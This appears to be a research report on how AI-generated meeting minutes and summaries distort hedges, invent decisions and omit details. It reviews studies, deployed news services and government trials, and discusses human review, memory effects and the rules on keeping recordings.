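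A summary can keep a speaker's hedge and still overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broad claims still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". In the Mill Lane case, "new housing could worsen flooding in the town" keeps Ruiz's "could" but extends a warning about one site and one street to the whole town, an error that a program checking only for the hedge would miss.

They recommend writing research summaries in the past tense, which is already the custom in minutes. "Doyle said water came into his basement twice last spring" is much less likely to overstate his account than "Creek Street floods".

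Some of Peters and Chin-Yee's advice conflicts with Belem and colleagues' results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that instruction. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction reduced distortion. The results also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims at zero, the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion there. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both may be right. A council or vendor would have to test instructions and temperature settings on its own meetings.

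### Hedges in spoken language

People at a hearing mostly don't read from text as carefully edited as a scientific paper. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used material closer to ordinary speech, the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. They had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarize each transcript, then compared how often hedges appeared, relative to length, in the summaries and the transcripts.

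Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that", became less common in the summaries. Formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily", became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Words that express certainty also became less common, so Wake and colleagues reject the simple explanation that summarizing made the speakers sound surer. The summaries read more like a textbook.

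The researchers had another model classify each video as medically sound or misleading. Given the full transcripts, it misclassified one of the 64 misleading videos as sound, compared with 32 when given the summaries. The summaries changed many things besides hedges, and the experiment doesn't show which changes caused the extra errors. But a summary that makes a rambling speaker sound like an expert could plausibly mislead human readers too.

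In a public hearing, this could affect residents more than officials. An engineer is likely to say "it is possible that", while someone from Creek Street may say "I kind of feel like". If a summarizer keeps only the engineer's phrase, the resident will seem to have made a flat assertion while the engineer still sounds appropriately careful. However, some of these phrases are only habits of speech, like those Hansard's reporters cut. Wake and colleagues also did not check individual claims.

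Doctors' notes are another case in which AI turns a conversation into an official record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 notes that three commercial products generated from 142 consultations, some real or acted and others written by the researchers. In one telephone consultation, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. The AI note records a physical examination as if it had happened, and includes a description of the rash.

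Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3 percent of the notes, but this figure counts errors of any kind, not just lost uncertainty. Such figures also depend on how the reviewing model is instructed. On a sample of suspected errors, the same model confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one.

Doctors' edits to AI drafts also provide evidence. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians finalized. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all the hedges from 3,135. Their most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

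Zhou and colleagues did not compare the drafts with the conversations, so their study can't show whether clinicians made these edits because the drafts sounded too sure. The AI may have reported the clinicians' words accurately, and the clinicians may have become more cautious when they had to sign the note. The word list was also very broad and counted "or" and "if" as hedges, so some of the edits probably had little to do with certainty.

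### The closest evidence from parliaments

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on hearings, but it tested answers to questions, not summaries. It used 20 meeting transcripts, eight of them from parliamentary proceedings. One set of models wrote questions that a participant might ask, and learned from earlier failures which kinds were hardest. An AI assistant answered from the transcript, and a separate judge scored each answer for faithfulness and completeness.

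Orderly debate seems to reduce how often GPT-5.2 makes errors, but not how severe they are. The model gave a poor answer to 3.4 percent of the questions about parliamentary meetings, compared with 7.0 percent for product-design meetings, where people talk less formally. However, 41 percent of its failures on parliamentary meetings were severe, compared with 22 percent of its failures on design meetings.

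The researchers then sorted all 1,049 failures, which came from three models and every type of meeting. The largest group, 27.3 percent, was overconfident paraphrase, in which the assistant turned a vague remark into a definite claim. Another 13.4 percent presented a tentative discussion as a settled decision, as Civic Sunlight's newsletter did in Concord.

Those percentages are shares of the failures, not of all answers. For GPT-5.2, the two groups together make up about 2 percent of all questions. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the system was searching for hard questions. In a comparison on five of the transcripts, it found about 2.5 times as many failures as random questioning did. But a summary contains many statements, any of which could be overstated.

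A council could run a more direct test. A clerk could pick 50 hedged or conditional statements from recordings of past hearings, have the software summarize those hearings, and check what happened to each statement. Asgari and colleagues have already written suitable checklist questions, including whether the summary preserves "the certainty and status of what was said" and whether it reports a decision without the condition it depended on. The first question would reveal the change to Ruiz's "could", and the second could easily be extended to cover Brandt's promised vote. A person should answer the questions, at least at first, because even the judge that Belem and colleagues used sometimes reported a change where there was none.

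## What deployed systems and official trials have shown

Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. It consists mostly of errors that people happened to notice and figures from those who make or sell the tools, though governments have also run a few tests of similar software.

### Civic Sunlight and Memorial Field

Civic Sunlight, which launched in October 2024, collects meeting transcripts from municipal websites and runs them through eight language models and its own code. On November 12 it sent readers in Concord, New Hampshire, a false report that the council "has approved funding" for two projects, a sports complex called Memorial Field and the Penacook Library Activity Center. According to the Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by A.I* (2024), the field still had no funding, and the library project had received its money years earlier and had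 recently opened.

Catherine McLaughlin, the newspaper's city reporter, had covered the meeting and knew that both claims were false. She thought the software lacked context and "just made something up". Both projects did come up at the meeting, but the software invented the council's decision. Tom Cochran, one of the two founders, told the Monitor that their first attempt, which put a transcript through ChatGPT, had produced huge numbers of such errors. They built the chain of eight models partly to solve that problem, but it still made this error.

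Neither the Monitor nor CJR mentions a correction. The founders did involve journalists by partnering with the Midcoast Villager, a Maine news outlet whose reporters look for leads in the summaries and then investigate the stories themselves. This protects the Villager's readers more than the newsletter subscribers, who in May 2025 were still getting text with no human-written words.

Another AI news service seems to have covered the same meeting more accurately. Citizen Portal's *Memorial Field Master Plan aims to transform community sports complex* (2024), dated the day after the newsletter, describes officials discussing the plan for the field. If it drew on the same meeting, the recording contained enough information to report the project's status correctly.

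Another summary misreported a decision about Memorial Field 16 months later. tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), which appears to be a machine-made summary of the council's meeting on March 9, 2026, begins by stating that the council approved funding for vehicles, Memorial Field improvements and tree planting. But its list of decisions shows that the council tabled both the purchase of two dump trucks and a project to remove bleachers at Memorial Field until a public hearing on April 13. A resident who read only the opening would think it was too late to object, when the hearing was still five weeks away. A program could have caught this contradiction without the recording by comparing the opening with the list. The summary also gives the meeting's starting time as "7:00 PM AM".

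### What 95 percent accuracy would mean

Cochran told CJR that Civic Sunlight's model is typically 90 to 95 percent accurate. CJR doesn't explain how he measured this or what the percentage counts. Suppose it means that 95 percent of the statements in a newsletter are correct, and that each statement is right or wrong independently of the others. The chance that a newsletter with 20 statements contains at least one error is then

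1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The table gives the same calculation for longer newsletters and for the lower end of Cochran's range.

| Accuracy per statement | At least one error in 20 statements | At least one error in 40 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 87% |
| 90% | 88% | 99% |

Errors are probably not independent, because one mistake often leads to several. Civic Sunlight's software transcribed Megunticook Lake as "Megunticock Lake". A speech recognizer that gets a name wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so a newsletter about the lake could contain the error five times and one about the school budget not at all. The two false claims about Concord appeared in the same sentence and probably had the same cause. Bad microphones also cause errors throughout a meeting.

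At a given accuracy rate, fewer newsletters contain errors when the errors cluster. If every 20-statement newsletter had either five errors or none, 95 percent accuracy would mean that one in five had errors. That share could be as low as 5 percent, if those newsletters were entirely wrong, or as high as 100 percent, if every newsletter had exactly one error. Cochran's figure is compatible with all of these, so a subscriber can't tell from it how often to expect a newsletter with errors.

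The figure also counts a misspelled lake name and an invented council decision as equal errors. If it covers only the statements in the newsletter, it doesn't include omissions. Cochran himself doesn't consider 95 percent good enough for the public, and said the remaining 5 percent creates a problem.

### Errors that a name check misses

Locunity, a startup in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses software to draft reports from videos of public meetings. The company gives the software a list of speakers and some background on the public body in advance, and an editor checks names, quotes and numbers before publication. In a profile of the company for the newsletter *News Machines*, the journalist Ulrike Langer reports that the software attributes quotes to the wrong person roughly one time in ten.

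Coastside News, a publisher in San Mateo County, runs Locunity's reports under the name "Coastie" and labels them as AI-generated. Its chief executive, Rich Klein, told Langer that one of the several dozen reports published so far had a substantive error, involving some arithmetic and a misidentified speaker. He said the editing was mostly checking the spelling of names, with help from readers who had attended the meetings. The publisher discloses that Klein has invested in Locunity.

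Those two error figures are hard to reconcile unless Locunity's editor is very good. If Coastside News published 36 reports with five quotes each, and the software misattributed one quote in ten, the drafts would contain 18 misattributed quotes, and the editor would have to catch 17 of them to leave only one. The editor may have done so, or several errors may have been published without any reader noticing.

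Checking names and numbers does not correct tone. In April 2026 Nancy Marsh, a director of a local services district, complained that Coastie often made discussions sound inflammatory. According to Coastside Buzz's *Sewer Authority Mid-Coastside Board Members Caution Staff on Budget Language* (2026), Marsh objected to reports that described a straightforward question as "pressing" for information and called the third monthly discussion of a difficult issue a "crisis". Marsh has a stake in how these meetings look, and someone else in the room might have thought the question was pressing. The second complaint is more convincing, since a problem the board has discussed for three months is not sudden. Marsh blamed the software for treating each meeting as a separate event, and suggested that a reporter spend 20 minutes on the phone with somebody who was there.

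Coastie has also affected what officials say. At a regional sewer authority's meeting on March 23, 2026, a finance official used the word "over" while presenting a budget report, and board members then cautioned staff about their wording, worried that the bot would overstate the significance of one word. Federal Reserve officials similarly became more guarded when they learned that the public would read their transcripts.

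Citizen Portal appears to publish some articles that no person has read. In July 2026, it ran *Audit and identified issues* (2026) as a story about Phippsburg, Maine, but the text was the software's own list of problems with a draft. The transcript gave an applicant's surname in two forms and contained no tally for a vote. Seven months earlier, Citizen Portal's *Content eligibility flag* (2025) had presented readers in Winter Harbor, Maine, with an internal note that their meeting qualified for coverage. The automated check in Phippsburg was rather good, since a clerk would want to know about both problems, but somebody needed to receive the results.

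Both articles carried a notice that AI makes mistakes and a link for reporting errors. Open Council Network's *AI-generated content and accuracy* (2026) explains that its summaries draw on agendas and related documents as well as transcripts. The extra documents should help with names and figures, as they did in OSynth. But an agenda describes what officials planned to discuss, so a summarizer could report an item that the council never reached.

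### Minute in British councils

The UK government piloted its Minute tool with 22 councils in 2025. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, the government's web page on the tool, reports that in early tests in central government, Minute cut the time to complete the minutes of a one-hour meeting by an hour. In September 2026 the page still described the full analysis as "forthcoming" and gave no error rate.

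The missing error rate matters because time saved is a poor measure of quality. Officers would save the most time by approving every draft without reading it. To interpret the hour saved, a council would need to know how long officers spent checking the drafts and how many errors remained afterward.

The LGA's report on the pilot, *Community led innovation in local government*, draws on a questionnaire that all 22 councils completed. The LGA, which represents English and Welsh councils, wrote the questions with the team that built Minute and the ministry now developing it for councils. A questionnaire is a reasonable way to learn whether officers like a tool and what they use it for, but it can't be used to count errors they didn't notice.

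West Berkshire Council was an early user of Minute, and in February 2025 it offered to work with other councils on improving its template for the tool. Its officers have the final say over the minutes, but the council has given no figures on how much of a draft they change.

Better evidence may come from the housing and local government ministry, which is turning Minute into a service called Local Transcribe. The service focuses on frontline work such as social care, where researchers have looked at how staff check AI notes. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes preparations for a trial that will compare the tool with councils' existing ways of working, a comparison the pilot lacked. The team also plans to monitor quality and bias automatically, so that it can "move away from periodic manual reviews". Giving up manual reviews seems premature, because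 LLM judges often miss changed meanings and misattributed remarks. The ministry could keep a few to check the automated monitoring.

In central government, DSIT announced a simpler version of Minute on September 2, 2026, and said access was expanding across departments, according to the tool's sign-in page, *Transcribe meetings and generate draft minutes using AI*.

### Perth's 5 to 4 vote

In Australia, the City of Perth considered AI-drafted minutes but decided against them. Staff already used Microsoft Copilot to help record budget workshops and informal sessions with council members, and they wanted to extend it to three committees, on audit and risk, the chief executive's performance, and policy and governance. Palmer (2026), in *Staff Woes Forcing City of Perth to Turn to AI*, reports that eight people in key governance and support roles had left since the previous August. Under the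 proposal, Copilot would produce only a draft, which the minute-taker would review.

On April 29, 2026, the City of Perth council voted 5 to 4 against a staff proposal to use AI, according to *City of Perth Knocks Back Staff Plea to Use AI* (Palmer, 2026). Councillor Viktor Ko asked who would be responsible if AI minutes were wrong. Lord Mayor Bruce Reynolds saw no reason to change a method that had worked for years. Supporters argued that AI would help overstretched staff.

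Much of the argument was about who could check the record. The deputy lord mayor, David Goncalves, warned that AI can hallucinate, misattribute remarks and drop context. He thought human oversight could manage these risks, and proposed letting council members get confidential copies of the recordings or transcripts. Staff replied that these were working materials, which state law gave members no automatic right to see. The council rejected his proposal 7 to 2.

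Goncalves had identified a real weakness in how members approve minutes. Those who can't hear the recording have to check the draft against their own memory, which is a poor guide to exact wording. Minutes written by a person, which the council chose to keep, have the same weakness.

Perth's council members voted on what they expected to go wrong, so their decision is not evidence that Copilot makes bad minutes. Palmer's reports describe no errors from the sessions where staff were already using it, and the council did not compare Copilot's drafts with handwritten minutes.

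### An Australian trial from 2024

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, compared a language model's summaries with summaries by its own staff. Both summarized a sample of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon Web Services ran the test for ASIC between January 15 and February 16, 2024. Riotact (2024) reports that the test used Llama2-70B, a model from Meta, with instructions to focus on references to ASIC and explain what they meant. ASIC staff were given the same instructions.

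Reviewers marking the summaries found that some contained wrong information, misplaced context, lacked nuance and missed what the submission had emphasized. Those summaries turned out to be the model's. The news site Crikey's headline verdict was "Worse than humans in every way", as quoted by interest.co.nz.

The ASIC trial is now dated. It used Llama2-70B, which came out in 2023, and iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* notes that the team had little time to improve the model's performance. ASIC expected later models to do better. The task also differed from summarizing a hearing, because the submissions were written documents and the model had to find what they contained about one organization.

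The design is now more useful than the result. Staff and software summarized the same documents under the same instructions, and people marked both sets of summaries, which provided the human baseline that the Minute pilot and the Perth debate lacked. A council could repeat the exercise with a current model and a few recorded hearings.

The public learned about the trial because senators asked about it. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* shows that ASIC's answer reached a Senate committee on July 5, 2024, almost five months after the trial ended. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that Senator David Shoebridge, who had requested the answer, welcomed the trial but argued that agencies should disclose such tests routinely.

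### Ontario's medical note-takers

More recently, Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested software that drafts a doctor's note from the audio of a medical appointment. The agency was choosing which vendors to approve for health care providers. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of conversations between clinicians and patients, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later examined the reviewers' comments on the 20 approved vendors.

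All 20 systems made errors. Nine added information that was not in the recording, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These numbers count systems, so they don't give the share of notes with errors. The 20 systems produced 40 notes from two recordings, and a system that invented information may have done so in one note or both.

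| Problem | Systems, out of 20 | Notes affected, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 | 9 to 18 |
| Wrong drug | 12 | 12 to 24 |
| Missing mental health details | 17 | 23 |

If the six systems are among the 17, the count of notes with missing details is exact, because 11 systems had one such note each and six had two. But 58 percent is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary appointments, because all the notes came from just two recordings. If one recording had a drug name that was hard to hear, many systems could have failed on the same word.

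The vendors also produced their notes offline, with nobody observing. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. A vendor that did so would presumably have submitted its best version, so the true error rates would be higher than the measured ones.

The errors had little effect on which vendors won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4 percent, and a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points, with no minimum for accuracy, so a system could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

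Doctors had guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding that requirement, giving accuracy more weight and a minimum score in future purchases, and making vendors demonstrate their systems live.

The test took place before the approved list came into use in April 2025, so newer versions may be better. A consultation is easier than a council meeting in some ways, since it usually has two speakers close to the microphone. The omissions are the most relevant finding for councils. They were the most widespread problem, as they were in Kirstein and colleagues' meeting summaries, and nothing in a fluent note prompts a doctor to look for what is missing.

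A council buying a minutes tool can avoid Ontario's mistakes by playing vendors a recording of one of its own hearings, watching the software produce a draft, and rejecting any tool that gets a vote wrong.

### Time saved and meetings covered

Supporters of these tools promise faster minutes and coverage of meetings that no reporter attends. Minute's hour per meeting is the main official figure for speed. According to NDX, a government site where councils can try out digital tools, the software typically transcribes a 45-minute meeting in five to ten minutes. Most of the remaining time goes on checking.

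Checking AI output can take longer than writing the minutes without it. Kal McKay, who takes minutes in Canterbury, New Hampshire, tried the transcription service Otter in 2024. For one meeting, McKay and another secretary compared ordinary minutes, a human transcript and AI minutes. McKay (2025) reports in *AI in local news* that the AI minutes took four times as long as the human minutes because somebody had to correct the transcript first. McKay spent an hour training the software to transcribe the planning board's term "abutters", meaning owners of neighboring land, instead of "butter".

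That result comes from one meeting in a room with poor sound, and speech recognition has improved since. Minute's figure comes from early tests by the government that built it. Both results could be right, because the time saved depends on the quality of the recording and how carefully someone checks the draft. A council could find out how much time the software saves by timing its clerk on a few meetings with and without it.

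The case for wider coverage is stronger. CJR reports that the number of journalists working in Maine fell from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years. Alex Seitz-Wald of the Midcoast Villager said his newsroom had never had enough staff to cover every town in its area, including the island of North Haven, but could now read a meeting summary and follow up. Cochran said adding a meeting to Civic Sunlight costs about $25. Locunity's chief executive said one newspaper reporter covers 450 elected officials in Contra Costa County, California. Locunity follows 100 local jurisdictions.

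Many of these meetings would get no report at all without an AI summary. An imperfect summary that leads a reporter to a story is clearly better than no report, but a false one that goes straight to residents may not be. It can also create work for the town. McKay estimates that each resident who calls or visits because of a false report takes about 20 minutes of staff time, so three would take an hour, which Cochran's $25 doesn't include.

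### Why these cases don't give an error rate

The public cases don't give the number of errors or the number of statements or summaries checked, so they can't establish an error rate. Civic Sunlight, for example, had published other newsletters by the time of the Concord error, but nobody has reported checking a random sample of them against the recordings.

Errors are also easier to catch where a reporter covers the meeting. The Monitor could correct the record in Concord because its own reporter had covered the meeting there. In a town with no reporter, where these newsletters are most useful, the same error could easily go unnoticed. Suppose one service covers cities with newspapers and publishes 20 invented council decisions in a year, and people flag half of them. Another covers towns without newspapers and publishes 200, and people flag one in 20. Each service would have ten known errors,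 although the second made ten times as many.

Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. A reader who knows the town can recognize a false funding decision or a misspelled lake name, but most readers have no reason to suspect that a summary has left out the only councilor who objected, as the second Mill Lane summary did. Collections of known cases will therefore underrepresent omissions relative to inventions. A lack of known cases does not show that a tool is accurate, since it may just mean that nobody has checked.

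A publisher could estimate its error rate by picking 20 newsletters at random and having someone compare every statement with the recording. If each newsletter had 20 statements and 20 of the 400 were wrong, the error rate would be 5 percent, with a margin of about 2 percentage points either way, assuming errors were independent. Since errors cluster, the true margin would be wider, and checking more newsletters would help more than checking longer ones. To count omissions, the checker would have to watch each meeting in full, which would take about one working week at two hours a meeting.

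## Whether human review and correction procedures catch the errors

Councils that use AI to draft minutes usually respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person checks the draft. At West Berkshire that person is an officer, and in Perth it would have been the minute-taker. No published study appears to have counted how many errors these reviewers catch in council minutes. The closest evidence comes from social workers, who check AI notes of their own conversations, and from experiments on memory.

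### How social workers check AI notes

British social workers have taken up AI note-taking quickly. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one tool in 2025. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studied the use of these tools in 17 English and Scottish local authorities. Its researchers held 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organization for adult social care. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers who buy or evaluate them and with outside experts.

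The interviewees liked the tools but had seen them make serious mistakes. In one case, the AI note described signs of suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any. The social worker spotted this and deleted it before the note reached the authority's system. *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, CELCIS's transcript of a webinar where the Institute's Oliver Bruff presented the findings, gives other examples. Some notes contained the wrong people's names. Others focused on the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed a record of how the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

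Every authority expected the social worker to correct such errors, but there was little agreement on how. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the note into the system. Others checked it line by line, and a few of those said the tool saved them no time. Parker reports that some people spent hours checking.

A reviewer with two minutes can read a one-page note once but has no time to listen to any of the recording. Someone reading that fast could still notice a garbled name or a sudden mention of suicide, because both look out of place, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Parker makes a similar point that a slight bias across many notes may be harder to spot than a plainly false statement.

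Reviewers may miss errors even when they check a transcript against the audio. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* examined a speech recognizer with an error rate of 10.3 percent. About 60 percent of its errors replaced one word with another, and two-thirds of those replacements sounded at least moderately like the right word, so sound-alikes made up roughly 40 percent of all errors. A reviewer who reads the transcript while listening could easily hear the written word instead of the one that was spoken.

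None of the social workers thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen errors in the records of colleagues, who were presumably just as confident. One interviewee, quoted in Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, described a child's file that contained wrong names and a conversation about a cat because nobody had proofread the note properly.

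The interviews show a range of habits but not how common each one is, and they can't give an error rate. Bruff said it was hard to tell how often errors occur because each authority runs its own evaluation and mostly measures time saved. One social worker recalled that the team discussed how people used the tool and how much time it saved, "rather than a quality aspect".

Dumfries and Galloway, a council in southern Scotland, checks notes twice. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, said in the webinar that staff must edit every note and take ownership of it, and that line managers then check that records are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. Requiring staff to edit and own their notes is sensible. The managers' check is mostly about style, since a manager who wasn't in the room can't tell whether a child said what the note reports, and stiff prose would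 be more likely to fail it than a false statement written in a warm, natural way.

### What people assume when a human has checked

People care a great deal about whether somebody checks AI notes. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026), the researchers randomly gave each English carer one of three descriptions of an assessment of someone's care needs. In one the social worker took notes by hand, in another an AI tool took them and the social worker checked the summary, and in the third the AI tool took them and the text didn't mention a check.

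The third version scored far worse on nearly everything the researchers asked about. The AI version with a check did better than handwritten notes on whether the process seemed transparent and whether it gathered enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on whether the process treated the client as a person.

This evidence measures trust, not accuracy. The carers learned that a social worker had checked the summary, but not how carefully. If a clerk skims the draft for two minutes, the council can truthfully tell residents that a human reviewed it, and on this evidence many of them will be satisfied.

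Reviewers also need a transcript or recording to check the summary against. For *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues tested an early AI recap system with seven users on their own work meetings. The users found that the recaps could miss important details, and that crediting a statement to the wrong colleague could damage relations in the group. They wanted access to the transcript or video to recover the context. The system is now outdated and the sample was tiny, but all seven users had attended the meetings and their memories still weren't enough to fill in what the recaps left out.

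### How a wrong summary changes what people remember

Members who approve minutes normally compare the draft with what they remember. But reading the draft may change their memory of the meeting, in which case the comparison doesn't work.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) used two short animated clips of a red car turning at an intersection and hitting a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, except that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries, five per model for each clip. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), an account of the paper, adds that every summary had between seven and 21 mistakes and that one said the pedestrian never entered the road.

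In the memory experiment, 328 people watched one of the clips. A day or two later, they read a summary of it and took a test of 12 two-choice questions. The key question was which sign the car had approached.

| Summary that people read | Chose the right sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |

On an unrelated question about whether the scene took place by day or at night, 96.6 percent answered correctly, so people hadn't forgotten the clip in general.

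The 39-point gap somewhat overstates the damage, because part of it comes from accurate summaries reminding people of a sign they had forgotten. The researchers also introduced the error themselves by editing AI summaries so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign. The experiment shows what a specific, plausible error can do, and the 20 unedited summaries show that these models make plenty of errors, but nobody has yet tested the effect of errors the models make on their own.

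In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza disputed what such experiments measure, pointing out that someone who never noticed the sign has no memory to distort and will naturally believe the summary. The dispute hardly matters for council minutes, because a member will vote to approve the error whether their memory has changed or they never had one.

In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), researchers told some participants that AI had written a summary and others that a person had. Both groups accepted the summary's false detail at the same rate, and people who distrusted AI were no better at rejecting it than those who trusted AI.

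PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment with written material, which is a little closer to minutes. Participants read an article, then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots introduced false points, while the others were accurate. Participants then said which points had been in the article. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn’t just lie* reports that people who got the misleading versions retained less of the true information and felt less sure of what they did remember. If that happens with draft minutes, one invented line could make a member less willing to challenge other lines.

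### How a council meeting differs from a video clip

The finding about the missing collision has little bearing on meeting summaries. The models had to work out what was happening in a video, whereas a meeting summarizer works from a transcript, where the main decision normally appears explicitly.

The memory result transfers better, though unevenly, because members are likely to catch errors about themselves but miss errors about other people. Councilor Okafor will surely remember speaking against the Mill Lane rezoning, whatever the draft minutes contain. Participants in the experiment had no such stake in a road sign. But for everyone except Ruiz, the engineer, the difference between flooding that "could" worsen and flooding that "will" is about as forgettable as the sign was.

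The delay before councils approve minutes makes errors harder for members to catch. The experiment allowed a day or two between the clip and the summary, while councils often approve minutes two to four weeks after the meeting. Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues, who devised the stop-sign experiment in the 1970s, found that misleading information did more harm when people received it just before the test than when they received it straight after the event. A member who reads the draft an hour before the vote is therefore more likely to be misled by an error than one who reads it soon after the meeting.

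Council members have an advantage over the participants in the experiment, who had nobody to ask. Several members check the same draft, and one who remembers the meeting well can correct it for everybody.

Relying on AI notes may also weaken the clerk's memory of the meeting. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that clinicians who use AI note-takers sometimes don't recognize their own notes, or don't remember the patient at the next visit. A clerk who stops taking notes because the software produces a transcript could have the same problem, and would then remember little to check the draft against. Clerks would be prudent to keep a short handwritten list of motions, votes and who took which side. This would take little effort, and unlike the transcript, the list wouldn't share the software's mistakes.

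### Approval at the next meeting

Formal approval is the oldest safeguard. The clerk circulates draft minutes, and at the next meeting members propose corrections, the council accepts or rejects them, and the person presiding signs the result. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American bodies follow, a council can still amend minutes after approving them, even years later. Members who missed the original meeting may take part in the approval, although they have no memory of it.

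Suppose the Mill Lane hearing took place on May 12 and the clerk circulated the first AI summary as draft minutes, for approval on June 9. Okafor would probably object to the line that gave Brandt's support to the whole council. The other errors have weaker protection:

- Ruiz and Doyle aren't members, so neither can move a correction. Each would have to persuade the clerk or a councilor to do it.
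- If the invented flood study keeps Doyle at home on June 9, a correction that evening will fix the minute book but come too late for him.
- If Okafor wants the minutes to record her warning about flooding and most of her colleagues don't recall it, they can vote her correction down.

Disagreements over whether minutes are accurate are common enough that standard rules provide for them. Under the 2018 edition of the model standing orders from the National Association of Local Councils, which represents England's parish and town councils, a chair who believes the minutes are wrong but is overruled signs them anyway and adds a note of the disagreement. This is a reasonable way to end a dispute between people who remember a meeting differently, but checking a recording would be better.

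Approval shows only that no majority objected to a draft, not that the draft matches the meeting. Corrections also need checking, because a councilor who regrets a remark can now blame the software for it. A clerk who has the recording can check what was said without relying on anyone's account.

AI newsletters skip this procedure, and a subscriber who deleted the email has no draft to compare with a later correction.

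### Deleting the recording

Public bodies destroy many recordings soon after approving the minutes, and the rules often permit or encourage this. The same model standing orders tell councils to destroy recordings once they have approved the minutes. In the United States, the National Archives' general schedule for short-lived records lets federal agencies destroy a recording made for writing detailed minutes once the minutes exist and the agency no longer needs the recording. California's open-meetings law lets a council erase its own recording after 30 days.

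In California, then, the Mill Lane council could erase the May 12 recording on June 11, two days after approving the minutes. If the council delayed approval until July, it could erase the recording before any member voted on the draft.

These rules made more sense when a clerk wrote the minutes. The recording was an aid to the clerk, who had listened to the whole meeting and could later explain the wording. An AI draft has no such witness. Once the recording is gone, the only other account is the transcript, which may contain the same error as the minutes. If Creek Street floods the following spring and the town's lawyer asks whether Ruiz said "could" or "will", someone could settle it from the recording in a few minutes, but might not be able to settle it from the signed minutes and any transcript.

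Councils have reasons to delete recordings of meetings. Keeping two records of one meeting can lead to arguments over which is official, and recordings contain personal details that residents may regret sharing. Data protection law in Britain and the EU also bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. These reasons are strong for a closed session on a staff grievance but weak for a public hearing that the council has already streamed online. A council can declare the signed minutes the official record and still keep the recording so that people can check the minutes against it.

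New York's retention schedule for local governments requires them to keep recordings of board meetings for at least four months after the board approves the minutes. This is a small improvement on deleting recordings at approval, because it gives residents time to read the approved minutes and complain. But the recording may be gone if someone notices an error later. A council that uses AI drafts would do better to keep the recording for as long as anyone can challenge the decisions it covers.

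### Which rules are binding

Most of the binding law that affects AI minutes is older than the software and doesn't mention it.

| Rule or guidance | What it provides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Government Act 1972, England and Wales | The person presiding signs the minutes at the same or the next suitable meeting | Yes |
| California's open-meetings law | Councils may erase their recordings after 30 days | Yes, but deletion is optional |
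| New York's retention schedule | Recordings stay for at least four months after approval | Yes, as a minimum |
| UK and EU data protection law | Personal data must be accurate, and people can have errors about themselves corrected | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with an exception for reviewed text | Yes |
| National Association of Local Councils' model standing orders | Councils destroy recordings after approving the minutes | Only if a council adopts them |
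| Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) | Parliaments should keep human oversight of AI | No |

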